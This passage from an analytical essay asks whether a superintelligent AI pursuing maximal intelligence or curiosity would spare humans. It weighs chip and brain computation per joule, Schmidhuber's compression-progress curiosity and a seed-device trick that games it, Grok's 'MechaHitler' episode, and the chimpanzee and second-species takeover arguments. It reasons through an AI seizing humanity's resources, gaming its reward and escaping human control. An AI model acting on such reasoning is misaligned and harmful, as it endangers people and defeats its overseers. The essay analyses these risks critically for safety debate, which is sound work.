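In normal use, then, chips outperform the human by a factor of eight on Carlsmith's figure and fall slightly short on Sharma's. At Sharma's 10¹⁶, a brain does 500 times as much computation per joule as the chips. But only a fifth of the body's energy reaches the brain, and the panels deliver 80 times as much energy as the crops. Together these give the chips 400 times as much energy as the brain, which nearly cancels the brain's greater efficiency.

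The results also depend on how much solar power the land can supply. Patel suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that solar farms on 1% of the land of the United States could supply an average of one terawatt (a trillion watts). That is about 11 watts per square metre, roughly a quarter of the 40 assumed here, and would cut all the chips' results to about a quarter. Musk estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300s need about a gigawatt, including cooling, networking and spare capacity, which is about 3,000 watts each. At that rate, the plot could run two or three of them with closely packed panels, but not even one on Patel's figure.

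Some estimates for the brain are much higher. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second by one method and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by another. On these figures, the human makes about 10 to 800 times better use of the plot than the chips do. But brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so any such number depends on how one translates brain activity into operations. One can count an operation each time a neuron could fire, or count the arithmetic needed to model the cell in detail.

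The detailed brain models give higher estimates because closely imitating a brain takes more computing power, but an AI that wants thinking done has no reason to imitate brains closely. It would look for the way to do the same thinking with the least computing power. Carlsmith warns that his methods don't reveal this minimum, because the most efficient way of doing a task may resemble neither the brain nor current AI. The lower estimates are therefore more relevant to this kind of AI, and they weaken the case for keeping humans.

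With better hardware, chips would eventually do more computing than the brain, whichever estimate is right. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which at room temperature allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If chips and brains both worked at this limit, the chips would still do 400 times as much, because they get 8,000 watts and the brain gets only 20. Carlsmith uses the same principle to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computation, though he doesn't think the argument is airtight. Nobody knows how close engineers can get to the limit. An AI that expected to get close, and planned over millions of years, might leave the farm alone for now and replace it later.

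### The Sun as building material

To capture the Sun's whole output, such an AI would need a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of collectors around the star. On Sharma's assumptions, current chips running on that output would perform 3.8 × 10³⁸ operations per second. The AI could also use the Sun's matter, which may be more useful to it than the light.

The physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how energy limits a computer's speed. A physical system needs time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and it needs less time if it has more energy. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/*πħ* logical operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, a very small number from quantum physics. By Einstein's *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations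 per second. An ordinary laptop is far slower because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its particles, where it can't be used for computation, and because it uses billions of electrons to store one bit.

Lloyd's computer also wouldn't have to use up its energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy use only for erasing information, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that computers could in principle do any calculation without erasing anything. An AI with such technology would want matter mainly to build computers from. It would see the Sun, which holds about 99.9% of the solar system's mass, as a store of material that was being wasted as it shone, and the planets as smaller stores. It would value a mountain or a city by its mass, and the people in the city would make no difference to the total unless the AI also counted their thinking.

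Lloyd warns that no one may ever reach this limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits a thousand times lower for computers that do many operations at once, and a billion times lower for computers that do them one after another. For a kilogram of atoms with one bit stored in each nucleus, working through one operation at a time, it gives 10³⁹ operations per second. That is still far more than a brain can do, so the lower limits barely improve humanity's prospects. Gravity is a more practical obstacle. Lifting the Sun's matter away would take about 20 million years of its present output, so an AI that wanted to work faster would need another source of power, such as an enormous number of fusion reactors. It might settle for a Dyson swarm. Either way, humans on Earth would lose their sunlight unless the AI left a gap for them.

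Lloyd argues in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all physical systems register and process information. A goal of maximising computation, taken literally, would therefore count the jostling of atoms in a rock as well as the operations of a computer. The designers would have to specify which computation counts as intelligence, and a careless definition might leave out human thought.

### When humans are less than 1% of the total

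Musk gave the interview on 5 February 2026, according to Ma (2026). If his forecast is right, AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in 2031 or 2032, and the human share of intelligence would fall below 1% later.

Whether that is plausible depends on how intelligence is measured. Musk asked how many "petawatts of intelligence" would be silicon and how many biological, which suggests that he was measuring it by the power it consumes. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 160 gigawatts. Patel put the world's computing capacity at 20 to 25 gigawatts, and Musk expects to launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI into space every year by about 2031. If he manages that, AI will overtake human brains in power use on schedule. Human brains would account for less than 1% of the total once AI used about 16 terawatts, which is less than the 20 terawatts that civilisation now uses for everything.

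Watts are a poor measure of intelligence, though, because a chip that did the same thinking with half the power would count for half as much. If we count operations instead, and assume a brain performs 10¹⁵ per second, humanity performs 8 × 10²⁴ per second. Sharma estimates that the world's AI computing in 2024 was between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²², at most about 0.14% of that. With chips that perform 10¹² operations per joule, AI would need 8 terawatts to match humanity and around 800 to reduce the human share below 1%. AI would reach both points sooner if chips were more efficient or if the brain performed fewer operations than assumed.

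The forecast could come true without people losing any resources, because the human share falls whenever the machine total grows. But a tiny share wouldn't protect people from an AI that maximised the total. As in the asteroid-belt example, the AI would gain just as much by taking their resources, however much it already had elsewhere.

### Counting minds and counting consciousness

An AI that counts minds has to decide how small a mind can be. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that a modern graphics chip could run an *emulation* of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, meaning a computer model that reproduces the activity of its cells. By Musk's power figures, the tennis-court plot could power two or three such chips. If each emulated worm counted as a whole mind, it would already make sense for the AI to replace a farmer with emulated worms.

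If only human-like minds counted, an AI with this goal might want more humans, at least until it could make minds it considered equivalent using fewer resources. The same report estimates that emulating a human brain in moderate detail would take a cluster close in capability to Colossus, xAI's giant data centre. A person needs far fewer resources and can live on food grown on an area the size of a tennis court. The AI would have no reason to make people comfortable, and it might prefer small people who ate little.

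If the AI is maximising conscious thought, humans have an advantage, because people know that they are conscious and don't know whether any machine is. Musk called consciousness "more of a debatable thing" than intelligence, but he said he doubted there could be understanding without it. Suppose the AI gives a probability *p* that its chips are conscious. If the chips on the plot do eight brains' worth of thinking, their expected conscious thought is 8*p* brains' worth, against 1 from the human. The AI replaces the human if *p* is above 12.5%. If better hardware raised the 8 to 400, a probability above 0.25% would be enough.

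So doubts about machine consciousness protect humans less and less as the machines improve. An AI that especially wanted to avoid creating a universe without consciousness might keep some humans in case machines weren't conscious, but it wouldn't need eight billion. It might not need whole humans either, and a brain that could live without a body would require only a fifth of the food.

### A goal of enough intelligence

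These results all apply to an AI that seeks as much intelligence as possible. Its designers could instead set a fixed target. Once the AI had reached it, more intelligence would be worth nothing to it, so its gain *G* from taking what humans use would drop to about zero in the inequality *G* > *H* + *O*. Chollet similarly distinguishes optimal skill from sufficient skill. He thinks sufficient skill is usually the more useful idea, because people normally want a task done well enough with as few resources as possible.

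| What the AI wants | Humans count for | With no limit, it replaces them | With a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computation | A small amount | When chips do more with the same resources | It can spare them if it meets the target elsewhere |
| Number of minds | One each | When it can make cheaper minds | Living humans count towards the target |
| One supremely able mind | Nothing, unless they help to build it | When their resources would improve it | It can spare them once the mind is able enough |
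| Conscious thought | A lot, while machines are in doubt | When it is confident enough in machines | Living humans may be the surest part of the target |

The size of the target matters less than where the AI gets the resources to reach it. Sharma calculates that humanity's present energy supply could support about 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second on current chips. A civilisation spread across the solar system could easily reach a target of that size, but an AI still on Earth and in a hurry could reach it fastest by taking over the power stations that people already use. Asking the AI to use as few resources as possible wouldn't necessarily help, because taking over what humans have already developed may use fewer resources than building something new. The target would have to explicitly exclude the resources that people depend on, or the AI would have to care about those people.

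Uncertainty can also give an AI with a limited goal some reason to keep acquiring resources. Suppose the AI values reaching its target at 1 and failing at 0, and is already 99.999% sure that it has succeeded. If dismantling Earth to build backup computers would raise its chance of success by one in a billion, its expected gain is a billionth of a unit. It would go ahead if it placed no value on humans, but valuing their survival at even a millionth of a unit would be enough for it to leave them alone. An AI that counted every extra mind might need to value their survival at billions of units. If the designers asked for enough intelligence to last for ever, the AI would also have to store fuel and matter for the distant future, and its limited goal could require almost as many resources as an unlimited one.

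## Whether a curious AI would keep humans because they are interesting

An AI that wanted as much intelligence as possible would have little use for humans once machines could do the same thinking with fewer resources. Musk hopes to avoid this by making the AI curious, because he thinks a curious mind would want to see what humans do next.

When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good might flip into its opposite, which people call the Waluigi effect. Alexander sees little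 evidence for the effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he has never seen it start praising Hitler. He adds that if such flips did happen, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

This version of the argument compares having humans with having nothing in their place. Anything even slightly interesting, such as a beetle, passes that test. But an AI that removed humans would replace them with something else, so the fair comparison is between humans and their replacement.

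Musk made that comparison in the 2026 version of his argument. He told Patel that if an AI that wanted scope as well as scale removed humanity, it would gain only a few more identical robots and lose the information that humans carry. In the inequality *G* > *H* + *O*, *G* would be tiny and *H* larger. This is a better argument, but it assumes that the AI would use the space for identical robots.

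Musk was still making this argument in October 2026, in his interview with Walter Isaacson, but in the months before, he sometimes sounded as if he was relying on luck. In July he told The Economist that superintelligence was inevitable and that AI was now part of his mission to preserve human consciousness, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) quotes his advice to "Look on the bright side". In August the investor Naval Ravikant warned that nobody could create God and put him on a leash. Musk's whole reply, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he ‘hopes AI is nice to us’* (2026), was "I hope AI is nice to us."

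Later that month he told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who built it first if nobody could control it. Under the argument from curiosity, it could matter because the first builder might still choose the AI's values, though making the AI curious would help only if its curiosity would protect people.

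### Curiosity as a formula

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), gives a definition of curiosity that a machine could follow. His agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, makes it possible to describe many falling apples without recording every detail of every fall. The agent earns a reward whenever it finds a better description:

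reward = *C*(old, history) − *C*(new, history)

*C* is the number of bits the agent needs to describe its history, measured first with its old method and then with its new one. Both methods describe the same history, so the agent gets no reward just for seeing more. Schmidhuber calls something beautiful if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting only while that description is getting shorter. A dark room is boring because the agent can already describe it in a few bits, and so is a screen full of static, because no description of it will ever get much shorter.

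Suppose an AI records a small town for a year, and the raw recording takes up 1,000 units of storage. Of these, 380 hold random data, like the results of coin tosses, that no amount of study could shorten.

| Year of study | What the AI works out | Storage before | Storage after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily routines | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | The language and who is related to whom | 600 | 450 | 150 |
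| 3 | The habits of each person | 450 | 400 | 50 |
| 4 | The exceptions to those habits | 400 | 390 | 10 |

The AI has now earned 610 units and can earn at most 10 more from this recording, because its total reward is the difference in length between its first description and its latest one, and the description can only get so short. It may lose interest well before it reaches that limit. Schmidhuber's agent gets bored with something it could still compress if the same effort would achieve more elsewhere, so this AI would probably have switched to a coral reef worth 200 units in the second year.

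The town could keep the AI interested by changing. If life goes on as before, a new recording takes only 390 units from the start, and the AI has almost nothing to learn. But if the townspeople adopt a new religion and take up a new trade, the recording might take 450 units at first and 390 once the AI has understood the changes, earning it a reward of 60. The AI could go on earning rewards indefinitely if the society kept changing in ways it could learn but had not foreseen. This is the strongest argument for Musk's claim that an AI would want to see where humanity goes.

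However, the AI would also learn how religions and trades tend to change, so the next upheaval might take only 400 units to record and be worth 10. Nobody knows how long people could keep surprising a superintelligence, but it would presumably learn much faster than they could invent new ways to live. Even a steady 60 units a year wouldn't save the town if the AI could gain 500 by using the land for something else.

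Schmidhuber also expects AIs' interest in humans to fade. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that AIs will be fascinated by humans as long as they don't understand life and civilisation, but will be much more interested in each other in the long run. He says much the same in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks humans will be safe anyway, mostly because the AIs will leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. His case for safety therefore depends mostly on where AIs will find resources, and their curiosity about humans may have faded by the time that matters.

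### Noise, hidden seeds and an empty solar system

In his early work on artificial curiosity, in 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded a program for its prediction errors, assuming it would learn from them. In 1991 he pointed out that such a program will seek out random noise and stay there, because nobody can learn to predict noise. An AI with this kind of curiosity might prefer television static to humans. Alexander has a similar worry about definitions based on complexity, since random noise is more complex than people and the AI might eventually replace people with noise.

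Rewarding improvement instead of error solves this problem, because static never gets easier to describe. But Eliezer Yudkowsky found another way to satisfy the formula, which he raised with Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009 and describes with Soares in If Anyone Builds It's *Taking the AI's Perspective*. The AI builds devices that each turn a short number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose the seed is 200 bits long and the sequence is a billion bits long. At first the AI needs about a billion bits to describe the sequence. Once the device reveals the seed, the AI needs only the seed and the rule for using it, so it receives a reward of nearly a billion bits. It can then start again with a new seed. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI could satisfy its goal thousands or millions of times faster this way than by talking to humans.

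The AI learns nothing worth knowing from these devices. An AI that really wanted to understand the universe might avoid them for the same reason that Omohundro expected agents to guard against counterfeit utility. But it would then be pursuing a goal other than compression progress, and its designers would have to specify that goal.

An AI's developers could reward it for how much it knows about the world as it actually is. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and empties the solar system to be sure. He also imagines one that is curious only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate the world without being anything it wanted to know about.

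Schmidhuber's agent would not clear the solar system of people, because it would find an empty one as dull as a dark room. An AI that enjoys learning would therefore treat people as a source of puzzles, while an AI that dislikes unanswered questions would treat them as a nuisance, although both might look curious to the engineers who trained them.

### Better uses for the same atoms

Even an AI that is curious in the way Musk hopes would have to find humans more interesting than what it could make from the same resources. Musk has compared humans with rocks and, in a video described in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, with gas, dust and asteroids. These comparisons are too easy for humans to win. Alexander asks how humans would compare with intelligent lizard-people, especially after an AI had studied humans for a thousand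 years. He also wonders whether the AI would be interested in the same things about humans as we are. If it found fingerprints fascinating and food dull, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It would have better options than keeping people, even though people have matching left and right sides and make many car wheels. It could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically, or build factories that made symmetrical objects faster. If only humans would do, it could clone the most symmetrical one and keep the copies in conditions that use few resources, much as farmers keep hens. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same reasoning applies to truth and curiosity, and that people miss it because those words sound nicer than "symmetry".

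The example is convincing for an AI that wants as much as possible of one thing, but less so for an AI that values variety. That AI would not necessarily use every atom in the most interesting way. Once it had plenty of the most interesting thing, it might gain more from a little of the second most interesting thing than from more of the first.

Suppose an AI values each kind of mind by the square root of its population, so each additional member adds less value and the billionth adds hardly any. Suppose also that one human uses as many resources as 100 machines. The AI gets the most total value when a small amount of extra resources would add the same value whichever kind of mind it supported. This happens when there is one human for every 10,000 machines of each kind.

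| Resources, in machines | Kinds of machine | Machines of each kind | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 990 billion | 99 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 million | 100 |
| 100 million trillion | 1 million | 100 trillion | 10 billion |

If there were only one kind of machine, the AI would find 99 million humans worth keeping. This is close to the situation Musk describes, in which the alternative to humanity is more of the same robot. But as Mowshowitz says, an AI that cared about differences could simply make its AIs different from each other. If it invented a million kinds of machine, it would still keep some humans, but only 100.

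The last row is more encouraging, because an AI with a hundred million times the resources and no new kinds of machine would want ten billion people. So an AI that valued variety in this way would leave more room for humans if its territory grew faster than its stock of designs. The early years would be the most dangerous, when the AI was still confined to one solar system but could already invent new minds easily.

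Whether a curious AI would keep humans depends on how it sorts minds into kinds. It might put humans in the same category as a machine that thinks and talks like them, and then keep only the machine because it takes fewer resources to maintain. It might also decide that the eight billion people alive today are not varied enough, and start altering them.

### Whether the AI would need living people

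Alexander thinks a curious AI could treat humans as scientists treat laboratory animals. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them. Alexander observes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Scientists have sometimes built colonies in which rats were happy and well adjusted, but once they had found out what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat would struggle before it drowned.

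A curious AI might not need people at all. He suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles, and then run simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as the residents of the game SimCity, who have few traits besides preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, learn what it could from simulations, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

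Crude simulations contain only what their designer already knows. The residents of SimCity, for example, will never found a religion. To learn something new about people, the AI would need simulations detailed enough to surprise it. With present technology, emulating even one brain would take far more resources than keeping a person alive. For some time, then, studying living people would take fewer resources than simulating them accurately. This advantage would disappear as computers improved.

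A more lasting problem is that the simulations would drift away from reality. Even a tiny error in a scan would grow, as errors in weather forecasts do, and before long the simulated society would be making different discoveries and fighting different wars. The simulations would show only what humans might have done, so an AI that wanted to know what they will do would have to wait and watch them.

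Whether a curious AI would want to know what real humans do depends on its kind of curiosity. Historians care about what actually happened, and would not accept a plausible alternative history of Rome in place of the real one. Physicists mostly want general laws, and care less about particular events. An AI with a physicist's curiosity could learn more about intelligent life from ten thousand simulated histories than from a single real one. Musk's argument depends on the AI having a historian's curiosity, but xAI's mission to "understand the universe" sounds more like a physicist's.

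An AI with a historian's curiosity would also have a reason to leave people free. If it wanted to see what humans do when left to themselves, confining them would spoil the experiment. This is probably the best reason for not interfering that curiosity alone could give it, but unfortunately it would also stop the AI from curing a plague or preventing a war.

### What the AI could not get back

Defenders of Musk's argument can point out that human history has happened only once. An AI could design a species with an equally rich past, but it could not learn from that species what Sumerian sounded like or how people on Earth began farming. An AI that destroyed the evidence could never recover it. Schmidhuber's agent treats its data as sacred because the data is "the only basis of all that can be known about the world".

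If humans are interesting, a curious AI has a strong reason to record everything about them before doing anything drastic. After that, it has more reason to preserve the records than the people. Schmidhuber's formula rewards an AI for compressing stored history, so the AI could keep making discoveries about humans long after the last one had died. It would lose only the information about what they would have done next.

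A curious AI also can't know in advance what it will want to find out, so it has a reason to leave Earth alone while it is uncertain. It can convert the planet later, but it can't bring humanity back if it thinks of a question that only living people could answer, just as a museum that has only the bones of an extinct bird can't discover how it sang.

Suppose the AI gives up 2 units of value by sparing Earth for another century, and thinks there is a 1% chance that in that time it will come up with a question worth 1,000 units that it can answer only by studying living humans. Waiting is then worth 10 units, so it waits. If after many centuries of study it puts the chance at 0.1% and expects it to keep falling, waiting is worth only 1 unit, and it stops sparing Earth. If it gave up only a hundredth of a unit by waiting, it would continue until the chance fell below 0.001%. So an AI could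 spare humans for a very long time to keep its options open if it lost almost nothing by doing so, but its reason to spare them would weaken as it learned more.

An AI's curiosity wouldn't protect very many humans. Studying a few thousand people with varied genes and cultures might answer most of the questions it could think of. An AI that wanted to see how large civilisations develop would need far more people, but it would have to be curious about civilisations in particular.

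### Giving an AI the right kind of curiosity

Even if somebody found a form of curiosity that would lead an AI to treat people well, they would still have to train the AI to have it. Alexander explains that developers shape an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and that many different goals can produce the behaviour they reward. An AI that uncovers Mayan cities in the Guatemalan jungle and sends probes to Neptune's moons would pass any test of curiosity, but it could still want to empty the solar system.

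On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Musk about his technical approach. Musk said that reality is the best test of whether an AI is seeking the truth, because a rocket with a design error blows up. He also wants debugging tools that can trace a mistake or an attempted deception to the part of the training that caused it, if necessary at the level of individual neurons. Patel objected that an AI could be right about physics while lying to people about what it was doing. He added that Nazi and Soviet scientists had made real discoveries, but nobody would want them to have more power. Musk replied that a scientist stuck in such a system may not believe in it, and gave the example of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun.

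Musk may be right about some of those scientists, but Patel's objection doesn't depend on what they secretly believed. Their success at physics didn't indicate how they would treat people. Similarly, testing an AI's designs against reality rewards accurate beliefs about rockets, but it can't reward the AI for wanting humanity to prosper. The debugging tools seem more promising because developers might use them to see what the AI was aiming at, provided that someone could recognise the right goal.

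Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It) that xAI's plan to build a truth-seeking AI has already misfired. After xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that Grok was too eager to please, and that the problem lay in the underlying model rather than the instructions. This is a clear case of developers asking for truth-seeking and getting something else. It is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want, though, because a chatbot that slips into a role may have no lasting desires.

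Alexander would rather build an AI that follows orders. Developers could test it on ordinary office work and correct its faults while it was still weak. If Musk ordered it to be maximally curious and it began dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to obey him. Musk doesn't expect humans to stay in control of a superintelligence. If he is right, an AI trained to follow orders might not stay obedient, and its own values would then matter more than any order.

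But if developers could reliably give an AI a lasting final goal, curiosity would be an odd choice. They could try to make the AI care about people directly, instead of making it curious and hoping that people stay interesting. Musk objected in 2023 that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. That is a real difficulty for questions on which people disagree, but very few people dispute that humanity should be allowed to live.

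## What the comparison with chimpanzees shows

No superintelligence has existed yet, so there is no record of how one treats people. The nearest precedent is how humans treated the other apes after becoming much more capable than them. Patel and Musk both appealed to this precedent in their 2026 interview but drew opposite lessons from it.

### From gorillas to a second species

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines became more intelligent than people, the fate of humans would likewise depend on the machines. The one advantage he saw for humans was that "we get to make the first move". An essay on the book published by WUNC (2014), an American public radio station, pointed out that some people hunt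 gorillas illegally while others work to save them.

In 2015, Bostrom used the example of chimpanzees to answer people who thought they could simply switch off a dangerous AI. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes him asking why chimpanzees haven't "flicked the off switch to humanity". The chimpanzees had reasons to, but humans can foresee threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be much better at that.

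The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its usual name, the *gorilla problem*, in *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. A review titled *Human Compatible Artificial Intelligence* quotes his account of its origin, in which the ancestors of modern gorillas "accidentally" gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago. Gorillas and humans still share almost 98% of their genes, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

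Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, turned the comparison into the *second species argument*:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what humans want.
4. Building such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Humanity would then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Of his premises, Ngo is most confident that the AIs will be more intelligent than humans, and least confident that they will be agents with large-scale goals. None of these premises is about apes, and he gives separate reasons for each. For example, he argues that many kinds of training reward an AI for pursuing goals. So someone could reject the comparison with apes and still accept his argument.

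AI Impacts, a research group, also describes a version of the argument that does rest on the comparison with animals. Humans dominate other species mainly because of their cognitive abilities, and when humans and animals want the same land, humans usually get it. If AIs surpass those abilities, the argument goes, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.

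The group lists three objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but doesn't rule the world. And human dominance may come more from culture, which lets people store and share what they learn, than from individual abilities.

Elephants do show that slightly more intelligence doesn't bring slightly more dominance, though much more intelligence might still bring dominance. Calculators are a weaker objection, since a superintelligence would by definition be better at nearly everything. The point about culture is probably right, because someone who grew up alone in a forest might not manage much better than a chimpanzee. But AIs could share knowledge more easily than people do, by copying whatever one of them had learned. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among AIs to be important in getting from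 human-level AI to superintelligence.

There is a bigger gap between losing control and losing most of the future's value. A well-loved dog has very little control over its life but may still have a good one. The comparison with apes can therefore support two different conclusions. One is that what happens to humans would depend on what the AI wanted. The other is that the AI would treat humans much as humans have treated apes. Bostrom and Russell use apes to argue for the first, while Musk uses them to predict how an AI would treat humans, and his prediction has changed.

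### Musk's warning and his reassurance

In an earlier interview with Axios, Musk used the comparison as a warning. He said that after humans pushed the other primates into small habitats, very few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remained. They lived in cages and zoos, and even their jungles were so narrowly defined that they were "sort of like big cages". He called this "one possible outcome for us". He proposed that humans merge with machines, using brain implants made by his company Neuralink. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, had similarly argued in 2017 that two species that both wanted to be dominant would come into conflict, and that a merger was probably the best outcome.

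By April 2023 Musk was using chimpanzees to reassure people. He told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he planned to build "TruthGPT", an AI that would try to understand the universe. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), he reasoned that an AI that wanted to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it. UnHerd (2023) reports that he compared this with how humans could wipe out chimpanzees but choose not to. According to the newsletter Botified, he said that "we're actually glad that they exist" and that people aspire to protect their habitat.

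Musk made the same point to Patel in 2026, when he mentioned the protected zones. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans too. Musk hoped for more, and said Iain Banks's Culture novels were probably the closest thing to a good future, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. In those novels, people live in great comfort and freedom in a society run largely by benevolent machines. Musk had replaced the chimpanzee reserve with a model from fiction, which isn't evidence about what a real AI would do.

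The warning and the reassurance are compatible, because humans have taken most of the apes' habitat and protected some of what is left. In both, humans would depend on what the AI wants. They differ over whether people should expect a similar loss or similar protection.

### What has happened to wild chimpanzees

Africa once had one to two million chimpanzees and now has fewer than 460,000, according to Wessling, Whiten and colleagues (2025), in *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*. That is a fall of at least 54%, and of at least 77% if the higher starting figure is right. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the best-known list of threatened species. Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016), in *Pan troglodytes*, its assessment of the species, gave these estimates for the four subspecies:

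| Subspecies | Estimated number | Current IUCN category |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 181,000–256,000 | Endangered |
| Central | About 140,000 | Endangered |
| Western | 18,000–65,000 | Critically Endangered |
| Nigeria-Cameroon | Probably fewer than 6,000–9,000 | Endangered |

An estimate from 2003 had put the total at 172,700 to 299,700. Part of the increase in the estimate comes from including a large population in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in an area that experts had thought was outside the species' range, and the increase doesn't mean that chimpanzees recovered. Humle and colleagues describe the overall trend as a decrease and suspect that the species will lose more than half its numbers between 1975 and 2050.

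The western subspecies has done worst, declining by 80% between 1990 and 2014, or about 6.5% a year, and disappearing from three of the eleven countries where it used to live. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* puts the number left at about 52,800, and more than a tenth of them live in areas set aside for large infrastructure projects. Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017) lists the main pressures on their habitat as small farms, plantations of crops such as oil palm and rubber, logging and mining.

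Poaching is the greatest threat to most chimpanzees, according to Humle and colleagues, although killing or capturing them is illegal in every country where they live. Hunters mostly shoot chimpanzees they happen to come across, but sometimes seek them out because they provide more meat than a small antelope. Others die in wire snares set for other animals. Farmers kill some, occasionally with poison, to protect their crops.

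Chimpanzees also lose their forests and catch diseases. West Africa had lost more than 80% of its original forest by the early 2000s. Ebola has spread through about 14% of the central subspecies' range since the early 1990s. Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues (2016) report that Gabon lost half its great apes to poaching and disease between 1983 and 2000.

These causes make each other worse. Until the mid-1990s, much of Central Africa was roadless forest that hunters struggled to reach. Governments have since assigned almost all the unprotected dry-land forest in the central chimpanzee's range to logging companies. Hunters use the companies' roads to enter the forest, and traders use them to take the meat to towns. Around many logging and mining camps, wild animals are the workers' main source of protein.

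### What protection has achieved

The protected zones Musk refers to exist, but many chimpanzees live outside them. Wessling and colleagues report that national protected areas cover only 17% of the western subspecies' range. In the Greater Mahale Ecosystem in Tanzania, about 75% of chimpanzees live outside the national parks, according to *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem*. In Guinea-Bissau, *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* puts this share at up to 35%.

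Protection can work where somebody enforces it. *Primates in peril* describes an assessment of 120 areas across Africa, which found that effective law enforcement did most to maintain great ape populations, followed by the long-term involvement of conservation groups. Humle and colleagues found fairly stable numbers in several protected forests in Uganda and in Rwanda's Nyungwe National Park. Maisels and colleagues found no statistically significant decline in central chimpanzees between 2003 and 2013, though *A new southern limit for the distribution of African great apes* describes the region's great apes as in severe decline.

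Some of the successes have not lasted, or were never as good as they looked. In 2016 Humle and colleagues thought that chimpanzee numbers in Greater Mahale were stable. The later study, which used ten years of nest counts, found a decline of 2.41% a year, or about 22% over a decade. Gorillas face similar uncertainty. In August 2026 IUCN released a new assessment of the eastern gorilla. *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla* (Solarz, 2026) presents it as evidence of both an urgent decline and a way to recover.

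Governments also tend to put protected areas where protection costs least. *Primates in peril* notes that protected areas around the world mostly lie on land that few people want to convert to other uses. Lowland forests, which are rich in primates, are at greater risk because companies can profit from farming them.

### Captivity and medical research

People have also used captive chimpanzees as stand-ins for humans. In 1961 NASA launched a chimpanzee called Ham on a short flight and another called Enos into orbit, to test whether astronauts could function in space. American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses and HIV over several decades. Chimpanzees' similarity to humans made them useful for this research and also led many people to think it was wrong.

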